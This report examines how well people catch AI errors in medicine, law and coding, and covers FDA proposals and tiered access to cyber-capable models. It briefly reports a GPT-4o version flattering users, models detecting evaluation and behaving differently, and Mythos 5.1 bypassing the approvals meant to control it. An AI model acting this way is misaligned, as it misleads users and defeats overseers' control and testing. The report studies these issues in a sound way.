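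Suppose a physician reviews every diagnosis the system makes. On the very hard cases, the system alone is right 83% of the time. If the physician corrects 36% of its errors, in line with the physicians' own success rate, accuracy rises by 6.1 percentage points. But wrongly overturning 7.4% of the system's right answers would cancel that gain. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a possible gain of 9.4 points, which overturning 11.8% of the right answers would cancel. Both gains are probably overestimates, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

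Doctors sometimes pass over good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Like the laypeople in Oxford, the physicians gained little from a tool that did well by itself. The model is now old, and doctors have had two years to learn how to use such tools.

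The radiologists accepted too many wrong suggestions, while these physicians seem to have underused correct ones. Telling professionals to be more sceptical would address only the first problem and could make the second worse, so they need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

Professionals can catch an AI's errors more easily when they can check its answer against other evidence. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, the Google system that took patients' histories at the Boston clinic. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist can notice that a finding is missing from the report without being a better diagnostician than AMIE.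 The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help. Because they reported the hallucinations themselves, though, the 6.5% figure may leave out errors they did not recognise.

A human check may therefore be most useful for the facts that go into a diagnosis. In Microsoft's simulation, the answers to the system's questions and the results of the tests it requested came from an existing case. In a hospital, a patient may misremember a dose, or a laboratory may report a false value, as happened with the chloride reading in the bromism case. Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments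 with physicians' independent assessments.

The scores are also a poor guide to how well the system would serve somebody at home. MAI-DxO reached 83% by ordering tests as it went. A layperson can answer its questions but cannot order a scan or examine their own abdomen as a doctor would, so the same model would work less well for the public.

### Fabricated citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and people file documents that cite them. Looking up a decision to see whether it exists takes far less expertise than reading a mammogram, so these filings mainly test whether people check the citations.

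Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. He also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and says the database does not track all fake citations. Others have counted the US entries by who made the filing.

| Source and date of count | US cases | Involving lawyers | People representing themselves |
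|---|---|---|---|
| UNC Law Library, start of June 2026 | 1,058 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Vaquill, 12 October 2026 | 1,492 | 587 (39%) | About 885 (59%) |

The first count comes from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which warns against treating this as a problem only for people without legal training. The second comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor. Vaquill gives the total and the number of lawyers' cases, and notes that about 20 entries name neither group and one names both. The figure for people representing themselves follows from these numbers.

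These counts don't show how much more likely laypeople are than lawyers to file a fabricated citation, because comparing rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. If both groups filed the same number, the laypeople's rate would be 1.5 times the lawyers' rate. If lawyers filed ten times as many as laypeople, the laypeople's rate would be 15 times the lawyers' rate. If laypeople filed twice as many as lawyers, the lawyers' rate would be higher.

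The counts also depend on who gets caught. A lawyer who finds a fake case before filing never enters the database, and neither does a litigant whose fake case nobody looks up. A judge may discuss a lawyer's invented citation because the lawyer could be penalized, yet dismiss a layperson's weak claim without mentioning the citations. But opposing lawyers may check a layperson's filings more closely because they expect to find mistakes. Nobody can correct for these effects using the database alone.

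Cases involving lawyers are becoming more common. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 such US decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Greater use of AI and better detection must account for some of the rise. But by 2026 any lawyer could have read about colleagues who had lost money or clients this way, and hundreds of filings with fabricated or misrepresented material still reached a judge.

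Specialised tools have not removed the problem. Two of the lawyers' cases from spring 2026 involved CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal research service Westlaw. In one of them, *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court disqualified the lawyer without pay and referred the matter to the bar, which can discipline its members. In the other, a court in Alabama reprimanded the lawyer, ordered payment of about $55,600 in costs and referred the matter to the bar.

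Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* explains that lawyers' ethical and professional rules do not bind people who represent themselves. Judges can still penalise these litigants, but are advised to balance enforcement against access to justice. Some courts forbid both lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI, and others require anyone who files a document to certify that they have verified it.

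The 25 US entries that Charlotin's database listed for 1 to 8 April 2026 show the difference in treatment. Of the 18 involving people who represented themselves, 15 ended with a warning, an admonishment or no recorded penalty. In the other three, the court struck out a document or dismissed the case. Of the seven involving lawyers, two ended with warnings, three with orders to explain why the court should not impose a penalty, and two with penalties, including *Farris*. The sample is small, and some of the matters were unfinished.

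Fines for laypeople are rare but can be large. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the database had received monetary penalties since mid-2023, one of them for more than $66,000. Charlotin told the outlet that fabricated material is often only one reason for a penalty, and that many of these litigants are also vexatious. A court can also dismiss a layperson's claim "with prejudice", which bars the person from bringing it again.

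### Supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, changes and runs software with little help. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn these requests off, so that the agent acts without anyone approving each step.

Even users who leave the requests on may pay little attention to them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure does not prove this, since a careful user would also approve most requests from an agent that is usually right. To judge how well users check requests, one would need to know whether the other 7% included the dangerous ones.

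In February 2026, Anthropic published data on new and experienced users. The table combines figures from Resilient Cyber with figures from jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's report.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Rate at which users interrupt the agent | 5% | About 9% |

For the first measure, the new users had fewer than 50 sessions and the experienced users had about 750. For the second, the new users had about ten. With practice, people seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, attributes the change partly to growing trust and adds that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

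Whether this is safer depends on the work. A user who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. If the agent deletes a customer database in two seconds, the user can't interrupt it in time and needs a backup. Experienced users may be more likely than new users to keep backups, but neither percentage in the table measures that. The table also groups users by their experience with one product, and some of the "new" users will have been programming for 20 years.

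Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates knowledge of the task from practice with the tool. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules the program must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

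| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (highest level) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task brings most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A company that admitted only professional programmers would exclude many people who use the agent almost as well.

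The study is weaker evidence about why experts do better. The model's ratings of expertise took into account what users asked the agent to verify and who corrected whom. People who check carefully were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the results cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of checking. Experts and novices also run into different kinds of trouble, although Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and estimated values.

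The study also does not measure how often people notice damage, because it records only trouble that shows up in the transcript, such as an error message or a complaint. If an agent removes a security check without mentioning it and all the tests pass, the session may count as a success, whether the user is an expert who overlooked the change or a novice who could not have spotted it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe what happens to the code afterwards.

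### Knowledge, checking and the institution

Professionals could be safer because they know more, because they have a habit of checking, or because they work in institutions with colleagues, records and the prospect of being held liable. Most of the studies mix these factors, though to different degrees.

Knowledge is the protective factor with the strongest evidence. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, non-specialists accepted more errors than specialists, and people who understood a coding task recovered more often when it went wrong. However, the knowledge has to match the task. A dermatologist who asks a chatbot about a heart drug has a medical licence but may be closer to a layperson than to a cardiologist. Knowledge also gives only partial protection. When the suggestion was wrong, even the best group of radiologists gave the wrong rating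 more than half the time.

There is much less evidence that professionals reliably check AI output. Lawyers know that a brief should cite real cases and know how to look them up, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain their fabricated citations. Langham, writing for the Maryland bar association in July 2026, sensibly advises them to treat AI output as a draft from a first-day clerk, but their existing duties already required this. The physicians in Pakistan had recently studied AI's weaknesses and still did worse when its advice was wrong. The cardiology trial suggests that checking works when people do it, but it is hard to sustain when the system is nearly always right or when checking takes as long as doing the work oneself.

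The institution's effect is harder to judge because most of these experiments removed it. A radiologist in a reader study has no colleague to ask and no patient who might sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface, so there is some reason to think that professionals would be more careful at work than in an experiment. However, the threat of losing their licences has not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. How many such filings the threat has prevented is unknown, because there is no rate for lawyers who don't face it.

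Institutions help more visibly by catching errors that the user has missed. In every case in Charlotin's database, a court noticed the fabricated material, often before it could determine an outcome. But courts caught laypeople's errors as well as lawyers', because both had to submit their documents to an opponent and a judge. Patients who used AMIE in Boston had a similar check, because a physician supervised its use.

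This kind of protection depends on where someone uses the AI, so a professional can lose it. A paediatrician who asks a chatbot about her own child's fever at midnight still has her knowledge, but she has no nurse or pharmacist to catch a mistake and no record that a colleague will review. A company that restricts access by checking only professional licences cannot tell this use from use on the ward.

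## How is the US regulator approaching AI that patients use without a clinician?

A medical AI product can lose its professional safeguards one at a time as its maker offers it to more people. On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical therapy program for major depression, built on a large language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes how the maker starts with a prescription version and then widens its use in three more stages.

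| Stage | Intended users | Safeguard that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prescription | Adults with diagnosed depression who are not in therapy | The human therapist |
| 2. Over the counter | People with diagnosed depression | The prescriber, who decides whether the product suits the patient and follows their progress |
| 3. Diagnosis and treatment | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis, including the search for other causes |
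| 4. Several conditions | People who have been feeling sad | The restriction to one illness |

The FDA had no close precedent for AI mental health devices. It had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the briefing paper for the committee's meeting. The committee's chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, told members that the meeting was not about general-purpose chatbots, although many people already use those for emotional support.

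### With a prescriber still involved

In the FDA's scenario, a patient with major depression has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software at home. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman first asked whether the diagnosing clinician would still have a role, and the FDA told him to assume so. Goodman usually knows the therapists he refers patients to and trusts them to tell him if something goes wrong, so he wanted the software to send him regular reports. Before prescribing it, he would also want somebody to check for other causes of depression, such as thyroid disease or substance use.

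Members agreed that the product could help people who face long waits for an appointment or feel worst at one in the morning. They differed on how much the lack of alternatives should count. Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing argued that something is better than nothing if it comes with appropriate controls. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist, accepted this only if the benefits outweigh the risks. John Torous, also a psychiatrist, wanted to start from the worst case, in which wrong information leads to a death, and require proof that each chatbot does not cause such outcomes.

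The committee made several requests about trial evidence. Trials of digital therapy often compare people using it with people on a waiting list, which the neurologist Ray Dorsey said would exaggerate the benefit. He suggested giving the control group a basic wellness-advice app, so that participants would not necessarily know which product they had. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, asked makers to exclude as few people as possible from trials, because patients with severe symptoms or several illnesses will use the product whether or not they were included. Members also wanted trials to measure harms that depression questionnaires can miss, such as growing isolation.

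They asked for labelling that clearly says the user is talking to an AI and gives the product's purpose, who may prescribe it and the risks of overuse. Jackson wanted reminders of these limits inside the app and a way to reach a human with one tap.

Monitoring an AI product after release is harder than monitoring a drug because the product can change. Dorsey compared the program to fluoxetine, an antidepressant, and said that after a 12-week trial, regulators should still be able to tell that patients are getting fluoxetine. Liran recalled that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users absurdly. A therapy product that always ran on the newest version would have exposed people with depression to that behaviour. Torous pointed out that many such products combine one company's model with another company's further training, and either part can change.

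### Taking away the prescriber

Members were much less comfortable with selling the product over the counter, which would leave patients to decide whether it suits them and whether it is working. Goodman would limit it to people with minimal or mild symptoms, meaning a score below 10 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. He was not sure that a self-reported score could guarantee this. Bhatt's spoken summary extended the limit to moderate depression, but the approved minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), mention only mild cases. Even if the first score is accurate, mild symptoms can become severe within a couple of months, so the program would need to repeat the test and respond usefully when the score rose.

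Liran was very uncomfortable with a chatbot treating major depression alone, partly because it would leave it up to a suicidal patient to seek help. He would be much less concerned if an informed clinician monitored its use. Torous replied that this could become a token gesture, with one clinician watching a dashboard for five million patients. If the program raised an alert about only one in 1,000 of them each day, the clinician would have 5,000 alerts to handle.

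The maker would also need to sell only to people with a diagnosis. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, suggested that buyers scan proof of their diagnosis, or that the clinician who made it set up the app. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, pointed out that a relative might pick up the same phone. She wanted strong evidence that the program at least does not harm people who don't have major depression. Her request makes sense for any product sold to the public, because some users will always fail to meet the criteria.

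David McMullen, an FDA official, pressed the committee to say what evidence would be good enough. Liran asked for a randomised trial that a panel of experts independent of the study and the product had judged to be of high quality, much as for a new antidepressant. Dorsey wanted makers to show first that the product works under a clinician's guidance, and then to collect years of safety data on thousands of people. Even this demanding standard would leave rare harms undetected. If 3,000 people used the product and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 500 people among 500,000 users.

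The committee also wanted trials to show that the program performs as well alone as it does with a human involved. This is perhaps its most useful request, because such trials would measure what the clinician contributes. Without them, a maker could show that the over-the-counter version is better than nothing but not learn how much less safe it is without a clinician.

There was less agreement on labels. Torous thought of dietary supplement labels, which state that the product does not treat a medical condition. That statement would not work for this program, whose purpose is to treat depression. Jackson asked the FDA to define "therapy" and thought a product that did not use the word might count as a wellness app. A maker could then avoid most of the evidence requirements by changing the product's description without changing the software. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health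 Research, who spoke at the public hearing, doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. She opposed any over-the-counter device for major depression.

### When the software makes the diagnosis

At the third stage, the program itself diagnoses depression. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist, thought diagnosis might be easier to assess than treatment. She said a randomised trial showing that the software diagnoses as well as a human would probably be enough for her, but added that, as a computer scientist, she was more comfortable with AI than her colleagues were. She was thinking of Kintsugi, a company that had told the public hearing about using voice recordings to screen for depression.

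The psychiatrists disagreed. Liran said that depression has many possible causes, that text, voice and video can miss important ones, and that no AI system he knew of could diagnose it alone. Goodman said he knew of no biological marker or other firm standard for checking a diagnosis. He would compare the software's diagnoses with clinicians', exclude people with suicidal thoughts, and have the program ask a long list of questions to rule out other illnesses. Rariy was closer to Ho. She considered the voice a biomarker and would require a biomarker, but she wanted the software to stop working if it could not reach a diagnosis.

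Part of this dispute is about what a good trial would prove. The FDA records that Kintsugi validated its method against structured clinical interviews. Software that matches an interviewer perfectly will also miss what the interviewer misses, such as an underactive thyroid, which takes a blood test to detect. Ho's trial could therefore show that the software recognises depression, but not that it finds the cause. Liran's doubts about AI's diagnostic ability look weaker now that Microsoft's MAI-DxO has outperformed generalist physicians on difficult simulated cases. His point about missing information still holds, because MAI-DxO could order tests and a person at home usually can't.

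Dorsey looked for parallels in what people already do, such as taking a pregnancy test at home and starting folate supplements, or measuring their blood pressure and cutting down on salt. In both cases, the result is fairly clear and the treatment is hard to get badly wrong. He thought a depression program would need an extremely favourable safety profile to belong in the same category, and said the proposal sounded a lot like the practice of medicine.

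### Anyone who feels sad

The final stage removes the restriction to depression. The program can diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness, and its users may only have been feeling sad. Members had little time to discuss this version, and Bhatt introduced it while they were still discussing diagnosis. The minutes nevertheless describe it as the riskiest version, because each added condition is another one the software could confuse with the others. According to the minutes, it would need several layers of assessment and long-term research before release.

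Jackson suggested selling such a product the way US pharmacies sell pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Buyers show identification, and pharmacies record purchases to limit how much each person can buy. Clarkson was more worried about a divided health system in which affluent people see a clinician and everybody else gets a bot. The committee wanted a much higher standard of evidence for patients aged 21 and under, and was strongly uncomfortable with selling them any version over the counter.

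This last version resembles what a general-purpose chatbot already offers, except that it claims to treat illness. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in a randomised trial in which staff monitored every message. Jacobson warned the FDA against requiring prescriptions or a separate product for each diagnosis, because so many people already use unregulated language models. If strict rules keep purpose-built products off the market, people may turn to products that nobody has tested for therapy.

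Jacobson's argument is strong, but it depends on the purpose-built product being safer than a general chatbot, which its maker would have to show. The maker could run a trial that gives one group the new product and another a general chatbot, with staff monitoring both. This would test which is safer for people who are going to talk to some AI anyway.

### The two axes of the 2026 discussion paper

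On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in how the agency regulates these devices. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

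Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA proposes to place each function of a product on a grid, with risk rising along both axes. One axis measures how far the function directs or takes action, from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for a person's risk of a future heart attack or similar event, which leaves the decision open, with telling a patient to seek emergency care.

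A maker could not move its product down the first axis just by choosing softer words. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA believes an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This would affect the many chatbot replies that give detailed personal advice and then end with that phrase.

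Suppose a program reads a patient's messages and replies, "Restlessness that starts after a dose increase is often a side effect, and people with your history usually feel better on their previous dose. Talk to your doctor." The reply is plausible, but the restlessness could also mean the patient's depression is getting worse. The table shows where this hypothetical function would fall on the FDA's grid for each of two users.

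| | Psychiatrist | Patient at home |
|---|---|---|
| How far the output directs action | Far, because it points to a specific dose for this person | Equally far |
| Consequence of relying on it if it is wrong | Serious, because the illness gets worse on less medicine | Equally serious |
| Chance of noticing the mistake | Fairly good, since the psychiatrist knows the history and can ask about other symptoms | Poor, and the old tablets may still be in the bathroom cabinet |

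The function has the same position on the grid for both users, because neither axis accounts for who might catch the error. The FDA seems aware of this. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry different or greater risks than functions for professionals. Hall Render add that it also asks how the grid should apply to tools for generalists. That question is sensible because less experienced radiologists accepted more of an AI's wrong suggestions.

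If the FDA adopts the grid, it could rank patient versions as higher risk or treat the user as a third axis. A third axis would be clearer because makers could then see that they can reduce risk by helping users notice errors, as well as by making the advice less directive. The difference between patient and clinician versions may be larger under existing law than on the grid, because software that advises a clinician can fall outside device law if the clinician can independently review its reasoning.

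Covington points out that the FDA has also not said what evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid matches the three existing risk classes for devices, or which generative AI functions are devices. A company that makes a general chatbot therefore cannot tell from the grid whether its product would be covered.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing before release. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* quotes the agency as saying the approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Patricia Arean, a former official at the National Institute of Mental Health, had made a similar suggestion to the advisory committee. She proposed licensing therapy chatbots after experts examined who developed them, what treatment they claim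 to follow, and transcripts of their conversations.

The first part would be benchmarking, in which the maker runs the product through a large number of standard test cases. The second, clinical confirmation, would check whether the results hold up in more realistic conditions. HLTH (2026) lists several possible methods:

- The maker runs the product on past patients' data and compares its output with what happened.
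- The product talks to simulated patients, such as standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same case consistently.
- Independent clinicians review its output.
- The product runs in a real clinic, but its output does not influence anyone's care.

The maker might also run a prospective study, which follows real patients from the start. The methods would depend on the product's purpose and risk, so a low-risk product might need only some of them. The maker would have to test the finished device, even if another company had already tested the underlying model.

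Testing with standardised patients would be a large improvement on exam questions, because a standardised patient can hold back a symptom until the software asks about it and can present the same case to two versions of a product. Benchmarks are easier to repeat, but Ho warned in 2025 that language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than with patients.

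For products that patients use alone, the comparison with doctors leaves out the user's role. A doctor's examiners can assume that the doctor will take the history, examine the patient and make sure that the patient has understood. With a chatbot, the user has to do much of this, and users in the Oxford trial often failed to benefit from models that could produce the right answer. A chatbot could pass a test with actors and expert graders and still fail with ordinary users, because an actor who has rehearsed a case knows which symptoms belong to it and an expert grader knows what the advice should mean.

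To learn more about lay use, the maker could replace the actors with untrained people who choose their own words, as in a usability test, and record what they decide to do. It could also give the same cases to clinicians using the same chatbot, to measure how much worse the public does.

HLTH reports that the FDA is also considering whether to compare some devices with qualified clinicians doing similar work. This is the right comparison for a product that replaces an appointment, but many users would not have had one. At the 2025 meeting, Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health technology company Verily, said that offering a bot to somebody who would otherwise get nothing is very different from requiring it to outperform a human.

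### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

Testing every version of a changing product for years would keep useful products from patients. Covington reports that the FDA is therefore asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the product closely afterwards. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the 2025 committee, had suggested something similar. As his colleagues added to the list of outcomes that trials should measure, he worried that no product would ever pass. He proposed leaving some outcomes until after release, when makers would have to collect them for, say, 10% of cases each year.

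Following up users after release is attractive because it can include far more people than a trial. Suppose 500,000 people use the depression program in its first year and the maker follows up 10% of them. If none of those 50,000 suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate is probably below one in 16,000, or fewer than about 30 people among all the users. No maker is likely to run a trial that large before release, and the 3,000-person trial could rule out only a rate above one in 1,000.

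The obvious drawback is that 500,000 people have used the product before anyone knows the answer. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted makers to deal with changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly.

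The exchange is also riskier without a clinician. Dorsey reminded the committee that doctors report much of the harm that drugs and devices do, and asked who would report it for a bot that people use by themselves. The maker can see that somebody has stopped opening the app, but can't tell from that whether the person recovered or gave up. Following up with 10% of users is only reassuring if the maker reaches those who stopped using the app. Torous thought digital products could send safety data to the FDA automatically and almost in real time, but said the infrastructure did not yet exist.

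MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has begun a small pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), which exempts participating companies from authorisation before sale in exchange for collecting data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. TEMPO could show how well companies can monitor an AI therapist if they keep track of patients who drop out.

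### What the public comments asked for

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports classifying products by their independence and the consequences of error, but wants the FDA to refine the grid and use it to set expectations for evidence. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The request for more detail is reasonable, because a company cannot plan its trials around a grid that doesn't state the requirements for each square.

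Clinicians' groups focused on responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their products, on the grounds that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but their argument is strongest for products that patients use alone, where there may be no doctor to hold responsible. Trister had told the committee that the organisation that deploys an AI tool, not its developer, usually carries the legal risk at present. There may be no such organisation when a patient downloads a therapy program at home.

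Patients' representatives have mostly asked for broader oversight and better reporting. At the 2025 hearing, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, because many teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions use them for mental health support. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments, patients called for stronger reporting after release, according to Healthcare Dive. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, while device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

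Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a program that diagnoses and treats patients on its own could fall under both. The FDA chose not to address its legal powers in its paper, so the question remains unresolved.

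Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that the FDA still planned to develop a policy, which could take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance later still. Meanwhile, it set policy case by case, and in 2020 it began to authorise devices with pre-agreed plans for software updates, well before it had guidance on them. The first generative AI product that the FDA authorises for patients to use alone could set a similar precedent.

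## Can the stronger version be kept for vetted professionals?

AI companies have begun to limit who can get their most capable models, much as a prescription rule limits who can get a product, while offering the public a version with more safeguards. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

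### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that flag risky requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they block most biology research and high-risk security tasks, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The user usually gets an answer from an older, less capable model instead.

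Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the safeguards exist because people could misuse the model to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

The safeguards seem to hinder most users only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. The gap was wider for version 5.1 on a coding test, where Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos.

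Approved security workers gain more from looser safeguards than from a better model. In a test with 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Approval for security work therefore also loosens the safeguards on Opus.

### Malicious use and honest mistakes

Prescription rules mainly protect well-meaning people who lack the necessary knowledge, while Fable's safeguards are aimed at deliberately harmful use, which is close to what device makers call abnormal use. If a company cannot remove the danger through design, it can withhold the ability or choose who gets it.

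These safeguards do little to prevent honest mistakes. Anthropic treats blocking a harmless medical question as an error, and reports that its newer biology safeguards react to harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than the ones it launched with Fable 5. Someone who asks Fable what can replace the salt in their diet should therefore get the full model's answer, and nobody checks whether they can judge that answer.

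Medical AI services that admit only clinicians typically check a licence or registration number. They restrict access on the theory that a clinician will notice a bad answer. Their makers may also have a legal motive, because the US exempts some software that advises professionals from medical device regulation.

Skill makes a doctor less likely to harm a patient by accident, but it makes a hacker with bad intentions more dangerous. Anthropic asks some applicants for certificates in penetration testing. Although the skill they certify would make a malicious applicant more dangerous, the certificates make sense as evidence that the applicant does this work and has a reason to want the tool. They provide very little evidence about the applicant's character.

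A check on intent also has to be much stricter than a check on skill, because a few mistakes can do much more harm. If laypeople got into a clinician-only service and accounted for 5% of its use, the invented rates of uncaught errors from the start (1% for professionals, 4% for the public) would give an overall rate of only 1.15%. If a security programme approved 10,000 accounts and one in 2,000 belonged to an attacker, five attackers would have access, and one might be enough to shut down a hospital's computers.

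### What the programmes check

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two, called Blue and Red. OpenAI also vets organisations for biology research, as *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes. The table compares these programmes with a typical service for clinicians.

| Programme | Who can apply | Identity and employer | Purpose | Skill |
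|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus business details for organisations | Description of the security work | No proof required |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Business details, plus background checks on staff | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Accreditation, certificates or past work |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids | Part of the review |
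| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and other signs of trustworthiness | Authorised defensive work | May ask about security capabilities |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Same as Blue | Advanced security assessments | Same as Blue |
| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Research that fits the institution's mission | No proof required |
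| Typical clinician-only service | Clinicians | Licence or registration | Clinical work, usually taken on trust | Inferred from the licence |

Neither company's security programme requires applicants to show that they can recognise the model's mistakes. A company's newest security employee could get Defense Access and then damage a working system by accident. Anthropic also found in testing that Mythos 5.1 could sometimes bypass the approvals meant to control it, which an honest user may not be able to prevent. A licence is a better sign of skill, but even very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions from an AI.

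The two companies began with different ideas about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published the same month, announced plans to admit thousands of individuals. OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate. It preferred objective checks, such as verifying identity, that it could increasingly automate.

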